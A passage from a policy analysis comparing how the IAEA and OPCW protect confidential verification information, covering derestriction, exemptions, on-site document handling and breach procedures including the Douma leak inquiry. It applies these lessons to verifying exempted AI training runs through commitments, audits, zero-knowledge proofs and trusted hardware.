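The Board is therefore a limited audience mainly because it excludes journalists, companies and private researchers. Its papers form their own party tier, limited to IAEA members. This group differs slightly from the countries with safeguards agreements, since some countries have had agreements without being members.

How much the Board learns about a particular country depends largely on whether something has gone wrong. In an ordinary year it has no need for the fuel factory's accounts. But the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June and marked "For official use only", deals with Iran alone. The Director General sent it to both the Board and the Security Council, after the Board had requested such reports in November 2025. The agency's Statute also requires the Board to report any non-compliance to all members, the Security Council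 and the UN General Assembly. A government under suspicion therefore loses some of the secrecy that a cooperative one keeps. The OPCW, by contrast, circulates declarations whether or not a country is under suspicion.

Board papers can eventually become public. In March 1996 the Board decided to derestrict its documents two years after their date of issue, though it could shorten or lengthen that period in particular cases. It excluded the SIR and documents on its closed sessions. McIntosh and Burr report in *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* that they obtained the secretariat's proposal from a source outside the agency. Under that proposal, the two years would run from the end of the year of issue, so a paper from any month of 1994 would become public on 1 January 1997. The Board could also release excluded documents later if the reasons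 for restricting them no longer applied.

The same proposal acknowledged that nobody had defined the agency's two markings, "RESTRICTED Distr." and "For official use only", and that readers understood them differently. The OPCW, by contrast, defines its three labels. Member governments handled the IAEA papers under their own national rules, some more strictly than others.

Accounts differ on what happened after 1996. McIntosh and Burr wrote in April 2015 that the Board had released very few documents, had never officially announced the decision, and still kept even records more than 30 years old closed. Less than a year later, Australia told the Board that the agency had reviewed most Board records up to 2000 and derestricted them with a few exceptions. The agency may have done some of that work in between, or researchers may have had trouble obtaining papers that were already technically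 open. Even if Australia was right, the agency was more than a decade behind its own two-year rule.

McIntosh and Burr list Board records from 1958 and 1969 that researchers could not read at the IAEA in Vienna but could read in British or American national archives. Once every member government has a copy of a document, the public can see it as soon as one of them opens its copy.

### Exempted nuclear material

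The IAEA can exempt small amounts of nuclear material from safeguards at a government's request, and it keeps information about these exemptions. The 1968 rules in the NPT Briefing Book limit each country to a total of 1 kilogram of special fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, plus 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of heavily depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. Paragraph 37 of INFCIRC/153 uses the same basic limits.

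The kilogram is a weighted figure. For uranium enriched to a fraction e below 20%, the amount that counts towards the limit is

weight × 5e²

At 5% enrichment, a typical level for reactor fuel, the multiplier is 0.0125, so 80 kilograms of uranium would use up the whole allowance.

Under the Additional Protocol, a government must tell the IAEA the quantities, uses and locations of material exempted within these limits and update the information by 15 May each year. Inspectors may visit the locations selectively. The agency can therefore still keep track of material that is exempt from ordinary accounting.

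These annual lists are the closest nuclear counterpart to an AI exemption register, and they belong to the secretariat tier. Article 1 of the protocol carries over paragraph 5 of the safeguards agreement, so other governments have no right to read the lists. They may tolerate this partly because the amounts are small. A country can exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. A moratorium might exempt the largest AI training runs in the world, which would give rival governments more reason to ask who held the exemptions.

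### Article 15 and the chemical annex

The protocol greatly expanded what governments had to declare. They had to describe every building on a nuclear site and supply a map, report on research that used no nuclear material, and outline their fuel-cycle plans for the next ten years. Many wanted stronger promises of secrecy in return, which led to Article 15.

The Model Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to maintain "a stringent regime" that protects commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The Board must approve this regime and review it periodically. Britain wanted to delete a phrase that extended the regime to information from outside the protocol. Germany, Iran, the United States, Turkey and Nigeria resisted because they wanted one set of rules to cover everything the agency learned through safeguards.

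The article also lists what the regime must contain, and the list closely resembles the headings of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex. The negotiating record makes a connection plausible. In July 1996 Japan complained that the draft promised a stringent regime but provided no mechanism, contrasted it with the chemical annex, and then proposed its own list.

| Chemical annex | Japan's proposal, 1996 | Article 15, 1997 |
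|---|---|---|
| General principles for handling confidential information | General principles for handling confidential information | General principles and associated measures for handling confidential information |
| Employment and conduct of secretariat personnel | Conditions of staff employment | Conditions of staff employment relating to confidentiality |
| Measures to protect sensitive installations and data during on-site verification | Measures to protect confidentiality | No separate item |
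| Procedures in case of breaches or alleged breaches | Procedures in case of breaches or alleged breaches | Procedures in cases of breaches or alleged breaches |

Japan's four items follow the order of the annex's four headings, probably not by chance. But the record compiled by Rosenthal and colleagues contains no evidence that Japan copied them, and the committee reworked the list before adopting it. An intermediate draft put breaches under staff employment, but this changed after Germany objected that the procedures should not be limited to employment conditions. Protection during visits, the subject of the annex's third heading, is covered by a different article of the protocol, which lets a state limit what inspectors see on site.

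Article 15 resembles the chemical annex only in its headings. The annex sets out the main rules in the treaty itself, whereas Article 15 leaves them to the secretariat and the Board. The secretariat had argued for this approach. It wanted the protocol to contain a clear legal duty, but it expected to keep improving the practical measures and did not want them fixed in a treaty. The committee agreed. It did not adopt Korea's idea of an independent commission, drawn from a few states, to monitor whether inspectors followed the rules.

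The secretariat described its regime in a Board paper of 13 February 1997, GOV/2897. The regime had to protect both the information used in the secretariat's evaluations and the information they produced. In March the Board "generally endorsed" it, but members suggested several ways to strengthen it, and many supported consulting a group of experts from any interested government. Another paper, GOV/2959, followed on 14 November. The secretariat reported on the regime again in 1998, with notices reminding staff of their obligations, and in 1999 and 2002.

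Classification levels do not appear in Article 15 or in the paragraph on GOV/2897 in the IAEA's 1997 report to its General Conference, the annual meeting of all member states. Any published definitions of the agency's internal levels would probably be in GOV/2897 or GOV/2959, which were both due for release by the start of 2000 under the two-year rule. Outsiders can compare the OPCW's definitions of Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, but Article 15 and the 1997 paragraph give only the general duty and the list of subjects that the regime must cover.

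### What the secrecy protects

During the protocol negotiations, Germany argued that nuclear secrecy helps prevent proliferation, a reason that has little to do with commerce. In the late 1950s the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany agreed to classify centrifuge technology, which enriches uranium for reactors or bombs. Germany called this one of the most effective non-proliferation measures ever taken. Germany wanted to limit what inspectors could see during visits, but its argument is stronger against circulating plant details among all governments, since one of them might be looking for a bomb design or a faster way to enrich uranium.

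Much of a nuclear declaration, such as the fuel factory's monthly totals, is less dangerous than a centrifuge design, although the totals might interest a competitor or a thief. Paragraph 5 applies the same rule to totals and designs, keeping both from other governments.

Confidentiality may also have led governments to declare more. When the Board set up the committee to draft the protocol in June 1996, its chairman noted that members wanted the agency to follow strict confidentiality rules for the information it received and for the whole verification process. Brazil later argued for giving the agency less information because former inspectors would be difficult to prosecute for leaks. Nobody can know which governments would have rejected the protocol without Article 15, but they bargained over secrecy and disclosure together. As of 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which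 the IAEA had broken its duty under paragraph 5, though Iran has complained of leaks, and restricted Board papers often reach the press.

These limits make it harder for governments to check each other's declarations. Suppose a neighbour of the country with the fuel factory has satellite images of unexplained lorry traffic. Under the chemical system, it could compare the images with the plant's declaration. Under safeguards, it can give them to the IAEA, which considers all the information available to it, but the neighbour cannot find out whether they contradict what the factory declared. The protocol makes a narrow exception for trade. If a government reports exporting certain nuclear equipment, the agency may ask the importing government to confirm the details, which tells the importer something about the exporter's declaration. This reveals little because both governments already know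 about the transaction.

Governments have also had trouble understanding how the secretariat reaches its conclusions. In 2013 member states asked the IAEA to clarify its plans to tailor safeguards to each state as a whole. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) did so, but it was also restricted. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer whom McIntosh and Burr quote, wrote the same month that a perceived lack of transparency had triggered a tone of suspicion towards the secretariat. Any system that shares conclusions instead of declarations has this weakness, because governments have to trust the method and will want to see it described even if they accept that they cannot see the data.

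### The dispute over the Safeguards Implementation Report

The Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) is the obvious source for outsiders on how well inspections are going, but the 1996 decision excludes it from the two-year rule. The Board has historically been more cautious than the secretariat, which does not seem to be the main obstacle to releasing the report. Rockwood told a meeting in Washington in March 2015 that the secretariat had made numerous proposals to the Board to release it, and that she personally favoured doing so. People with experience of the agency told McIntosh and Burr that it was slow to release papers in general, partly because readers might misunderstand technical findings and partly because member states can ask it to keep information about them confidential.

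Another complaint is that the report has become less informative even for the governments that receive it. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, compares the reports for 2000, 2010 and 2015, concentrating on whether inspectors met their quantity and timeliness goals. The quantity goal requires enough work at a facility to conclude that nobody diverted a significant amount of material over an accounting period, usually a year. The timeliness goal requires inspections frequent enough to rule out an abrupt diversion.

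In 2000 the agency had 276 facilities with material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. The report for that year stated that inspectors had fully met the quantity goal at 88% of them and partly met it at another 7%. It also analysed the reasons for each failure without naming the facility or country. By 2015 there were no figures on goals at all, only on effort. The change is easy to see for enrichment plants in countries with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol:

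| | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants evaluated (2010) or inspected (2015) | 8 | 11 |
| Inspections | 73 | 249 |
| Person-days of inspection | 433 | 1,707 |
| Plants where inspectors met their objectives | 6 | Not reported |

A government reading the later report could see that inspectors had spent about four times as many days at these plants, but not whether the extra work had been enough.

FDD accepts part of the agency's position. It attributes some of the change to a move away from uniform inspection criteria, and says that a missed goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. A camera may have failed, for example, and inspectors would then look for another way to account for the material. In 2000, inspectors missed their goals at a third of enrichment plants, and someone who read only that figure might still assume those plants were suspect. Publishing an explanation with the figures,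 as the 2000 report did, would reduce that risk.

Small groups are harder to anonymise. The figures for 2000 cover only four reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, and inspectors fell short of the quantity goal at one of them. Anyone who knew the industry would have had only four candidates. Publishing totals for a handful of exempted training runs would create the same problem. Grouped results for the 182 power reactors in that year's report would have revealed very little about any one reactor.

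Governments that read the SIR make parts of it public. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reported that, for 2025, the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working towards it for 63 others that had both agreements in force. It also reported that the agency could not draw any conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. For Ukraine, the agency could draw a conclusion but not the broader one, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some of the material. Neither the EU's statement nor Australia's at the same meeting gave figures on how often inspectors had met their goals.

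## Information that inspectors may see but not take away

Inspectors read some information at the plant and leave it there, so it never reaches OPCW headquarters in The Hague or IAEA headquarters in Vienna. This site tier lies inside the secretariat tier, but a spy who broke into the secretariat's computers would not find the material.

### Papers that stay at the chemical plant

To check what the thiodiglycol plant declared, inspectors may need its site plan, process diagrams and customer list. Under paragraph 2(e) of the OPCW annex, the plant may keep such documents under lock and key on site if inspectors need them only to inspect that plant. According to the OPCW policy, this should be possible in most kinds of inspection. The Secretariat does not classify documents that stay at the plant, but inspectors must protect them at least as carefully as Highly Protected ones.

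A facility agreement sets out the detailed inspection procedures for one plant. Under the annex, it covers the areas inspectors may enter, on-site storage of confidential papers, sampling and analysis, access to records, and the use of instruments and permanent monitoring equipment. This lets the plant and the inspectors work out most disagreements before the visit.

Inspectors may also accidentally see things that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, such as a trial line for a new ink that they pass on the way to the thiodiglycol tanks. The annex forbids recording them. The policy applies the same principle to what inspectors wear and carry, because dust on a sleeve can reveal what a plant makes. Inspectors may have to change their clothes, leave personal belongings at the door, or send equipment to the Secretariat under joint seal for decontamination. As a last resort, the equipment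 stays at the plant.

Inspectors give the government a list and copies of the material they take away, so it knows exactly what has left. Under the policy, anything missing from the list is presumed irrelevant, and inspectors must return it or destroy it under the government's supervision. Inspectors need the government's consent to remove information that it considers confidential and of which it has no copy. This right is narrower than a veto, because the government cannot use it to hold material back once it has a copy, and cannot keep relevant facts out of the preliminary findings.

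### Nuclear drawings and managed access

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement, applies the same idea to nuclear design information, which describes a facility's layout and how material moves through it. The IAEA uses this information to decide where to take measurements and install cameras. If a government regards some of it as particularly sensitive, the agency must be prepared to examine it on the government's premises. The government then does not have to send it to the agency, provided that inspectors can readily examine it again. Without that condition, an inspector who noticed an unexpected pipe a year later would have to rely on memory to tell whether it was in the design.

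In the United States, a licensed company can ask for this treatment itself. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *§ 75.13 Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, it may ask the commission not to physically send a particularly sensitive document to the IAEA. The information must be something the company normally keeps confidential, and the request must identify the document or passage and give full reasons. The NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. If it agrees, it chooses a place where the document remains readily available to inspectors. A company that also wants the document kept from the public must request that separately.

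The OPCW policy has no comparable procedure for companies. Under a rule like the NRC's, an AI developer could argue, file by file, for keeping its training code at the data centre, and its own government would decide. Where the safeguards agreements permit, the NRC may also decide that the IAEA will not examine certain information at all. That goes beyond the site tier because it prevents inspectors from checking the information.

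Managed access can also prevent inspectors from seeing some things. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a government may ask the IAEA to arrange a visit so as to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. The government may tell the agency in advance where it expects to need such arrangements. They must still let inspectors do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

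The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits what inspectors can learn during challenge inspections, which one government can demand when it suspects another of cheating. Its Verification Annex lets the inspected government remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. The government may also ask inspectors to test samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products, so that they can check for weapons without learning the recipe of a commercial product. Several proposals for checking AI training similarly aim to let inspectors check specific facts without learning commercial secrets.

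### Who may read what does leave

The annex applies the need-to-know rule inside the OPCW Secretariat by requiring a formal description of each post that states what access its holder needs. For the most sensitive material, the policy requires written authorisation case by case. The Secretariat must also record who has had access to each confidential item, with the date and time, and regularly audit the records for computer files. These records cannot stop an authorised reader from passing on a secret, but they help narrow down who could have leaked it.

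The OPCW Secretariat must notify a country's government at least 30 days before an employee receives clearance to read confidential information about activities in that country. For inspectors, notice of their proposed designation meets this requirement. The Confidentiality Annex gives the government no veto over office staff, but the Verification Annex lets it refuse a proposed inspector in writing.

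Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards. The annex separately forbids them to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no time limit, so a former inspector who disclosed it in the sixth year would still break the annex's rule. An AI training method might lose its commercial value within five years, but any patients' records used to train the exempted medical model would still be sensitive.

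The Secretariat files plant information under a code, but this would conceal less in an AI exemption register. If a moratorium exempted only a few large runs, a reader could identify the medical project from a page listing 1,000 H100 chips from 1 March to 29 May, even if the page didn't name the project.

All these controls apply to people who work for the organisation. A government that demands a challenge inspection may also send an observer, who can see some confidential information if the inspected government grants access. The observer's government is fully responsible for protecting that information, and must have legal penalties comparable to those for its own officials. In the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's data centres, so it might become normal for inspectors to answer to another government, as the observer does.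 They list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their proposal.

### Weights, code and data

An AI developer mainly has to protect its training code, its training data, and the model's weights, which are the internal numbers that make up the model. Under Article IV of the draft on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the agency receives the code and can call for the weights, but its staff see the data only under supervision. The draft also requires safeguards against copying and access logs suited to the data's sensitivity. The agency may refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access.

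Only the data, then, has something like the protection of the locked cabinet in the chemical plant. The agency could hold its own copy of the finished model, which is the most valuable item. If the medical model had 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the file would be 140 gigabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

The agency could test the model without taking a copy. Its inspectors could question the model at the data centre and leave with the answers or a score, just as chemical inspectors can analyse a sample on site. They would need to be sure that the developer had not substituted a less dangerous model.

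Training code is harder to protect this way. Inspectors could read it on a computer with no network connection and take no notes, but the valuable part may be a single idea short enough to remember. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the code they read was the code the chips ran.

The data presents the opposite problem, since nobody could remember or even read most of it. Inspectors would have to look at samples, and would want to know that the developer had shown them the collection it used for training. All three checks therefore need some way to link what inspectors see to what happened during the run.

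### Fingerprints and repeated steps

A cryptographic commitment fixes information in advance without disclosing it. The usual tool is a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. If the information is easy to guess, such as the number of chips, a reader could uncover it from a plain hash by hashing every plausible number and looking for a match. Adding a long random string to the entry before hashing it prevents this.

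Before 1 March, the medical project could give the agency hashes of its code, data and starting weights, followed by a hash of each checkpoint during the run. The agency would hold a few pages of characters that are meaningless on their own. It could use them to show that the developer had not changed the evidence since, but someone would still have to open part of the evidence to check that the run complied with the exemption.

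*ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a way to do this when a client hires a provider to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The two sides fix the specification and a hash of the dataset before training starts. The provider records its work and seals the record before a random draw selects the steps to repeat. If the repeated steps give different results from the sealed ones, the provider fails the audit.

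In the full design, the random numbers come from a public source and the provider has to prove that each batch of data belongs to the agreed dataset. The tested version used locally generated random numbers and omitted the dataset proofs. A treaty would need both public random numbers and the proofs. A developer that could predict the numbers would know which steps would be checked and could falsify the others. Without the proofs, it could train on other data and still pass the checks, because its arithmetic would be correct.

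Random checks can cover a very large run cheaply. As Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, point out, if a fraction p of the records is false and a verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. A developer who falsified only two or three steps would probably not be caught.

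Rerunning a calculation to check it also has technical limits. AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the verifier has to accept small discrepancies, and a dishonest developer might hide something within that margin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that it may be impossible to know whether any other feasible training record could lead to the same weights.

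The main difficulty for confidentiality is that whoever repeats a training step needs its weights, code and data. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid some of this by having the trainer's own computers repeat the steps. Their software writes a signed record of every update and rechecks a random sample. In their experiments, which rechecked 1% of updates, it detected added, removed or substituted training data with near certainty at the levels that earlier research had found harmful. An outsider can then ask whether a particular text was used in training, without learning the training method.

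The outsider does need the starting state and the finished model, so this method would suit a developer that planned to publish its weights anyway. The software also runs on a machine the trainer controls, so Liu and Sharma disguise the part that signs the record and assume the trainer cannot forge or extract it. They designed the system to make scientific papers more trustworthy, and a government with an intelligence service would be a much more capable opponent than a researcher seeking a higher leaderboard ranking.

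### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts the existing systems by what they prove: that a particular model gave a particular answer, that a developer carried out every training step correctly, or that the training has some narrower property. Proofs of every training step would be the most useful to an exemption register, because they could show that a model came from the declared code and data.

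These also take the most computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call them impractical for large language models with current techniques and instead prove a weaker claim, the finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it cannot prepare the model for them. The developer then proves the committed model's score. The auditor learns the score and has to know the model's architecture, but sees neither the weights nor the training data.

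| System | What it checks | Largest model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, as cited by Liang and colleagues | Every training step | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds to prove one step |
| *Training Witnesses*, by Liu and Sharma | A signed training record, by random checks | 2 billion weights | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long |
| *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a test | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds to prove one short test |

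At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years, even for a model thousands of times smaller than the medical one. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that needs less than a second per step for a model of about the same size, which is still far smaller than one with billions of weights. They also cite a June 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang whose title asserts that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, so specialists disagree about how firm the limit is.

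Liang and colleagues timed the main components of *zkLLMPoT* separately, on artificial data, and added up the results, so 131 seconds is an estimate for those components and not the duration of a complete audit. The proof could show that the medical model reached a certain score on questions about drug interactions, but not how much computation the run used or what data went into it, which make up most of what an exemption is about.

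Proofs about training itself may become practical sooner for fine-tuning, where the developer can leave the original model fixed and train only a small addition. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a method that reveals hashes, budgets and whether the training followed a data policy, but hides the training examples. This method could suit an exemption for fine-tuning on approved medical records.

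*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training still expose the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the checker has to know what procedure the proof is about. Under the web draft the agency would have the code anyway, so the developer would lose little by giving it such a proof, but sending it to every government would reveal much more.

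### Equipment that both sides could trust

Checks that require access to the secrets could be run on shared equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Shavit, who wrote about verifying training runs in 2023, considered zero-knowledge proofs too inefficient at this scale and suggested using a neutral computing cluster that both sides trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how this might work. The trusted data centre would rerun a small part of the training, compare the resulting weights with the developer's record, and tell the verifier whether they matched.

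Repeating 1% of the medical model's 90-day run would take about 22 hours on 1,000 H100s, or nine days on 100 of them. Convincing both sides that the weights and architecture are very unlikely to leak is harder. *Mechanisms* suggests more secure chips, on-site staff with little outside contact, and limits on how much data can leave the building. It estimates that such a centre is one to six years away.

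A limit on outgoing data would protect large secrets much better than small ones. If only one megabyte could leave each day, a thief would need more than 380 years to extract the 140-gigabyte medical model, but could take about 20,000 lines of training code in a single day. Similarly, an inspector can remember an idea but can't memorize a whole model.

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to hash all the traffic. The design is meant to avoid relying on any processor that both sides have to trust, since a capable government might have tampered with it during design or manufacture. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and could later ask the developer to send the original data behind some of them to a secure facility for checking. A passive splitter on the optical fibre would give the developer a copy of everything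 sent to the verifier. The OPCW policy gives an inspected government similar assurance through its list and copies.

Their paper gives a design and cost estimates, and they expect a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. It focuses on data centres that answer customers' questions. The devices would not directly prevent a secret training run, but they would make it difficult to send the result out through the cables. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying it out of the building. The design does not address the secure facility, which is a separate problem.

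A chip could also do the checking itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could confirm that a training run met certain requirements without revealing the exact figures. For the medical project, they might report only that the run stayed within its permitted 3×10²⁴ FLOP. A rival government would then know that the run had kept to its limit, and if the register no longer published the exact total, a competitor could not calculate how efficiently the developer used its hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses a stricter kind of chip that would not run forbidden work at all.

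Writing such functions into a treaty would not add them to the medical project's H100s. *International Security Applications* suggests that if only a few of the new chips were available, governments might use them only to test finished models. Inspectors would then still have to count the ordinary chips and the days they ran.

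## How the OPCW handles breaches of confidentiality

If a rival ink maker obtained the thiodiglycol plant's customer list, and the plant's government suspected an OPCW inspector of passing it on, the breach procedures in Part IX of the OPCW policy would apply. The best-known case under these procedures followed leaks about an investigation in Syria and ended with a tribunal ordering the OPCW to pay damages to a man it had accused.

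### From an allegation to a report

A breach is any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, a government or a private body, whatever the intention or the consequences. An inspector who leaves the customer list on a train, where a stranger reads it, has committed a breach even if no harm follows. A person can also violate the duty to protect information without disclosing anything, by ignoring the handling procedures in a way that creates a clear risk of disclosure, such as taking the list home on an unprotected memory stick.

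The Director-General must open an investigation if there is "sufficient indication" of a violation, which means a reasonable belief based on facts that someone can state. The Director-General must also investigate any breach that a State Party alleges. The State Party should make the allegation in writing and, if possible, describe the information, the time and place of the leak, and the damage it expects. It does not have to prove anything first, and the Director-General cannot reject the allegation because it looks weak or politically motivated.

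However, the investigation can be very short. It begins with a preliminary review of whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable decision-maker to find a violation. If the plant's government can show only that a competitor has started telephoning the plant's customers, the Director-General may close the case there. If there is a prima facie case and the breach affects a State Party's interests, the Director-General must tell the Executive Council that an investigation is in progress.

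Investigators may collect documents, interview staff, consult the governments and companies concerned, and ask a government how it handled information from the OPCW. Staff must provide any relevant facts, but governments need to cooperate only "to the extent possible". The proceedings are confidential, and nobody may use coercion to get information.

During the investigation, a suspect who still works for the Secretariat may lose pay, certain duties or access to certain information. If the case appears serious, the Director-General may suspend the suspect. The suspect should receive a registered letter that gives the reasons and explains how to appeal. But if the early evidence points to a government, the Director-General can only propose protective measures for the Council to decide on.

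If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should send a progress report to everyone who will receive the full final report, except the suspects. If obstacles to the investigation look likely to persist, the Director-General may end it and ask for the Confidentiality Commission, a separate body for settling disputes, to consider the case.

The final report comes in two versions. The full version sets out the facts in detail and remains confidential. It goes only to those directly involved, including any accused staff and any government that made the allegation. The redacted version omits confidential material and irrelevant private details about staff, and any State Party may ask for it. The Director-General also summarises it in the annual report on confidentiality.

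The report should clear the accused if there was no breach. Otherwise, it should assess how serious the breach was, considering whether the person acted deliberately, which obligations they broke, what harm resulted or might result, and whether anyone gained. A good motive therefore does not prevent a finding of breach, but it might affect how serious the breach appears.

### Sanctions and immunity

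The possible consequences depend on who was responsible.

| Responsible | What can follow |
|---|---|
| Current staff member | The Director-General must impose discipline under the staff rules, and the person may appeal |
| Former staff member | The Director-General may issue a written censure, bar the person from future OPCW employment, or withdraw financial entitlements |
| Other person or company in a member country | The country's government may have to take legal action |
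| Member government | It must help to resolve the matter, explain how it handled OPCW information, and take appropriate legal action; the Director-General may also go to the Council |

The Director-General can punish former staff without asking the internal Joint Disciplinary Committee for its recommendation. This is quicker, but it removes a check on the Director-General's judgment.

An inspector who sold the customer list might also have committed a crime, but OPCW staff have immunity from national courts for their official acts, and may keep it after they leave. The Director-General can waive this immunity only if the breach is serious, the investigation has established individual responsibility, and damage has resulted. The accused may appeal the waiver. A member government should then start legal proceedings if the Director-General or an affected government asks it to, but each government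 decides whether its courts have jurisdiction. If the inspector has moved to a country outside the Convention, the Director-General can seek authority to encourage that country to act, but cannot compel it.

The Director-General makes almost every decision in this process, from opening and directing the investigation to issuing the report, choosing the punishment and deciding whether to waive immunity. A senior colleague may investigate, but that colleague also works for the Director-General. This concentration of authority is unlikely to cause much trouble when an inspector sells a customer list, but it is harder to defend when the inspector has a complaint about the organisation's own leadership.

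### The Confidentiality Commission

The OPCW annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff. If the thiodiglycol plant loses customers because an inspector sold the list, its owner cannot recover the loss from the OPCW. The policy does not require governments to pay compensation either, though they may agree to pay it separately. One likely reason for the OPCW's exemption is that member governments fund the organisation, so without it they would in effect be insuring one another's chemical companies.

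If the plant's government requested the investigation and is dissatisfied with the report, it may take the case to the Confidentiality Commission after trying to settle the matter through consultations. The Commission has 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regional groups. Governments nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any other office in the organisation. The Commission can also consider disputes between two governments that choose to use it, and confidentiality disputes that the Conference refers to it. Companies and inspectors may not bring cases.

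The Commission first tries to mediate, usually through a committee with one member from each region. If mediation fails, it writes a report with the basic facts and its recommendations, which do not bind either side. Two governments can agree in advance to accept binding arbitration instead, but the rules allow this only for disputes between governments. A government that blames the OPCW for a leak can therefore get only a non-binding recommendation, unless the OPCW agrees to a settlement.

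The Commission first met from 22 to 26 September 1997, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). Nearly 19 years later, OPCW (2016) announced that nobody had yet called on the Commission to resolve a dispute, though its annual meeting that May included a preparatory exercise. The announcement does not cover the decade since, which includes the Syrian leaks, but the Commission has no role in either side's account of the leaks. Any dispute it has settled since 2016 should be counted in its annual reports, which must give the number of disputes resolved by mediation and arbitration.

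The Commission has continued to meet, and the OPCW's Deputy Director-General welcomed its members in May 2024 (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). The OPCW also lists a November 2022 revision of the Commission's operating procedures. The lack of cases up to 2016 might mean that serious leaks were rare, that governments preferred to complain privately, or that they saw little point in seeking a recommendation the other side could ignore.

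### What leaked about Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in what many governments considered a chemical attack by the Syrian air force. The OPCW sent its Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not to identify who. The mission issued an interim report in July. In its final report, on 1 March 2019, it found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine.

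The first leak came that May, when the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics and activists, published a 15-page engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found in Douma and thought it more likely that someone had placed them by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. This suggested that rebels had staged the scene.

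That October, a second inspector spoke to an invited panel in Brussels under the name "Alex", according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a blog post critical of both inspectors. "Alex" was Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of the mission's first draft report and left the OPCW in August 2018. In late November and the following weeks, WikiLeaks published ten documents about the investigation.

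The OPCW's inquiry concerned only the engineering assessment. Fernando Arias, the Director-General, opened it in July 2019 on his own initiative, so no government had made a complaint that it could later take to the Commission. Syria had the most obvious claim to the information, but little reason to complain about a document that helped its case. Its mission did send the OPCW questions about the inquiry in April 2020 and asked for them to appear on the public website (Syrian Mission to the OPCW, *Note Verbal*, 2020).

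Arias put his deputy, Melono, in charge of the inquiry. Melono (2020) told governments in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* that two experienced outside investigators had assisted her. They interviewed 29 people and examined email records and other electronic evidence. The inquiry took about seven months, well past the point when the policy calls for a progress report.

### What the investigators found

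The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality*, published on 6 February 2020, refers to Henderson as Inspector A and Whelan as Inspector B.

According to the findings against him, Henderson helped the Fact-Finding Mission while working at the OPCW's command post in Damascus but was not a member of it. In July 2018 he contacted companies without authorisation about a study of the cylinders, and the mission's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. He engaged university professors anyway and told them the work was official. He later obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the instruction, and promised to give the university only public material.

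Henderson gave the professors a USB drive, which he said contained nothing confidential. The investigators found documents and images on it that the OPCW had classified as Highly Protected at the time. Henderson exchanged drafts with the professors through his personal Gmail account. He also showed the finished assessment to at least seven Secretariat staff who had no need to know its contents, and refused to name the people he had given it to.

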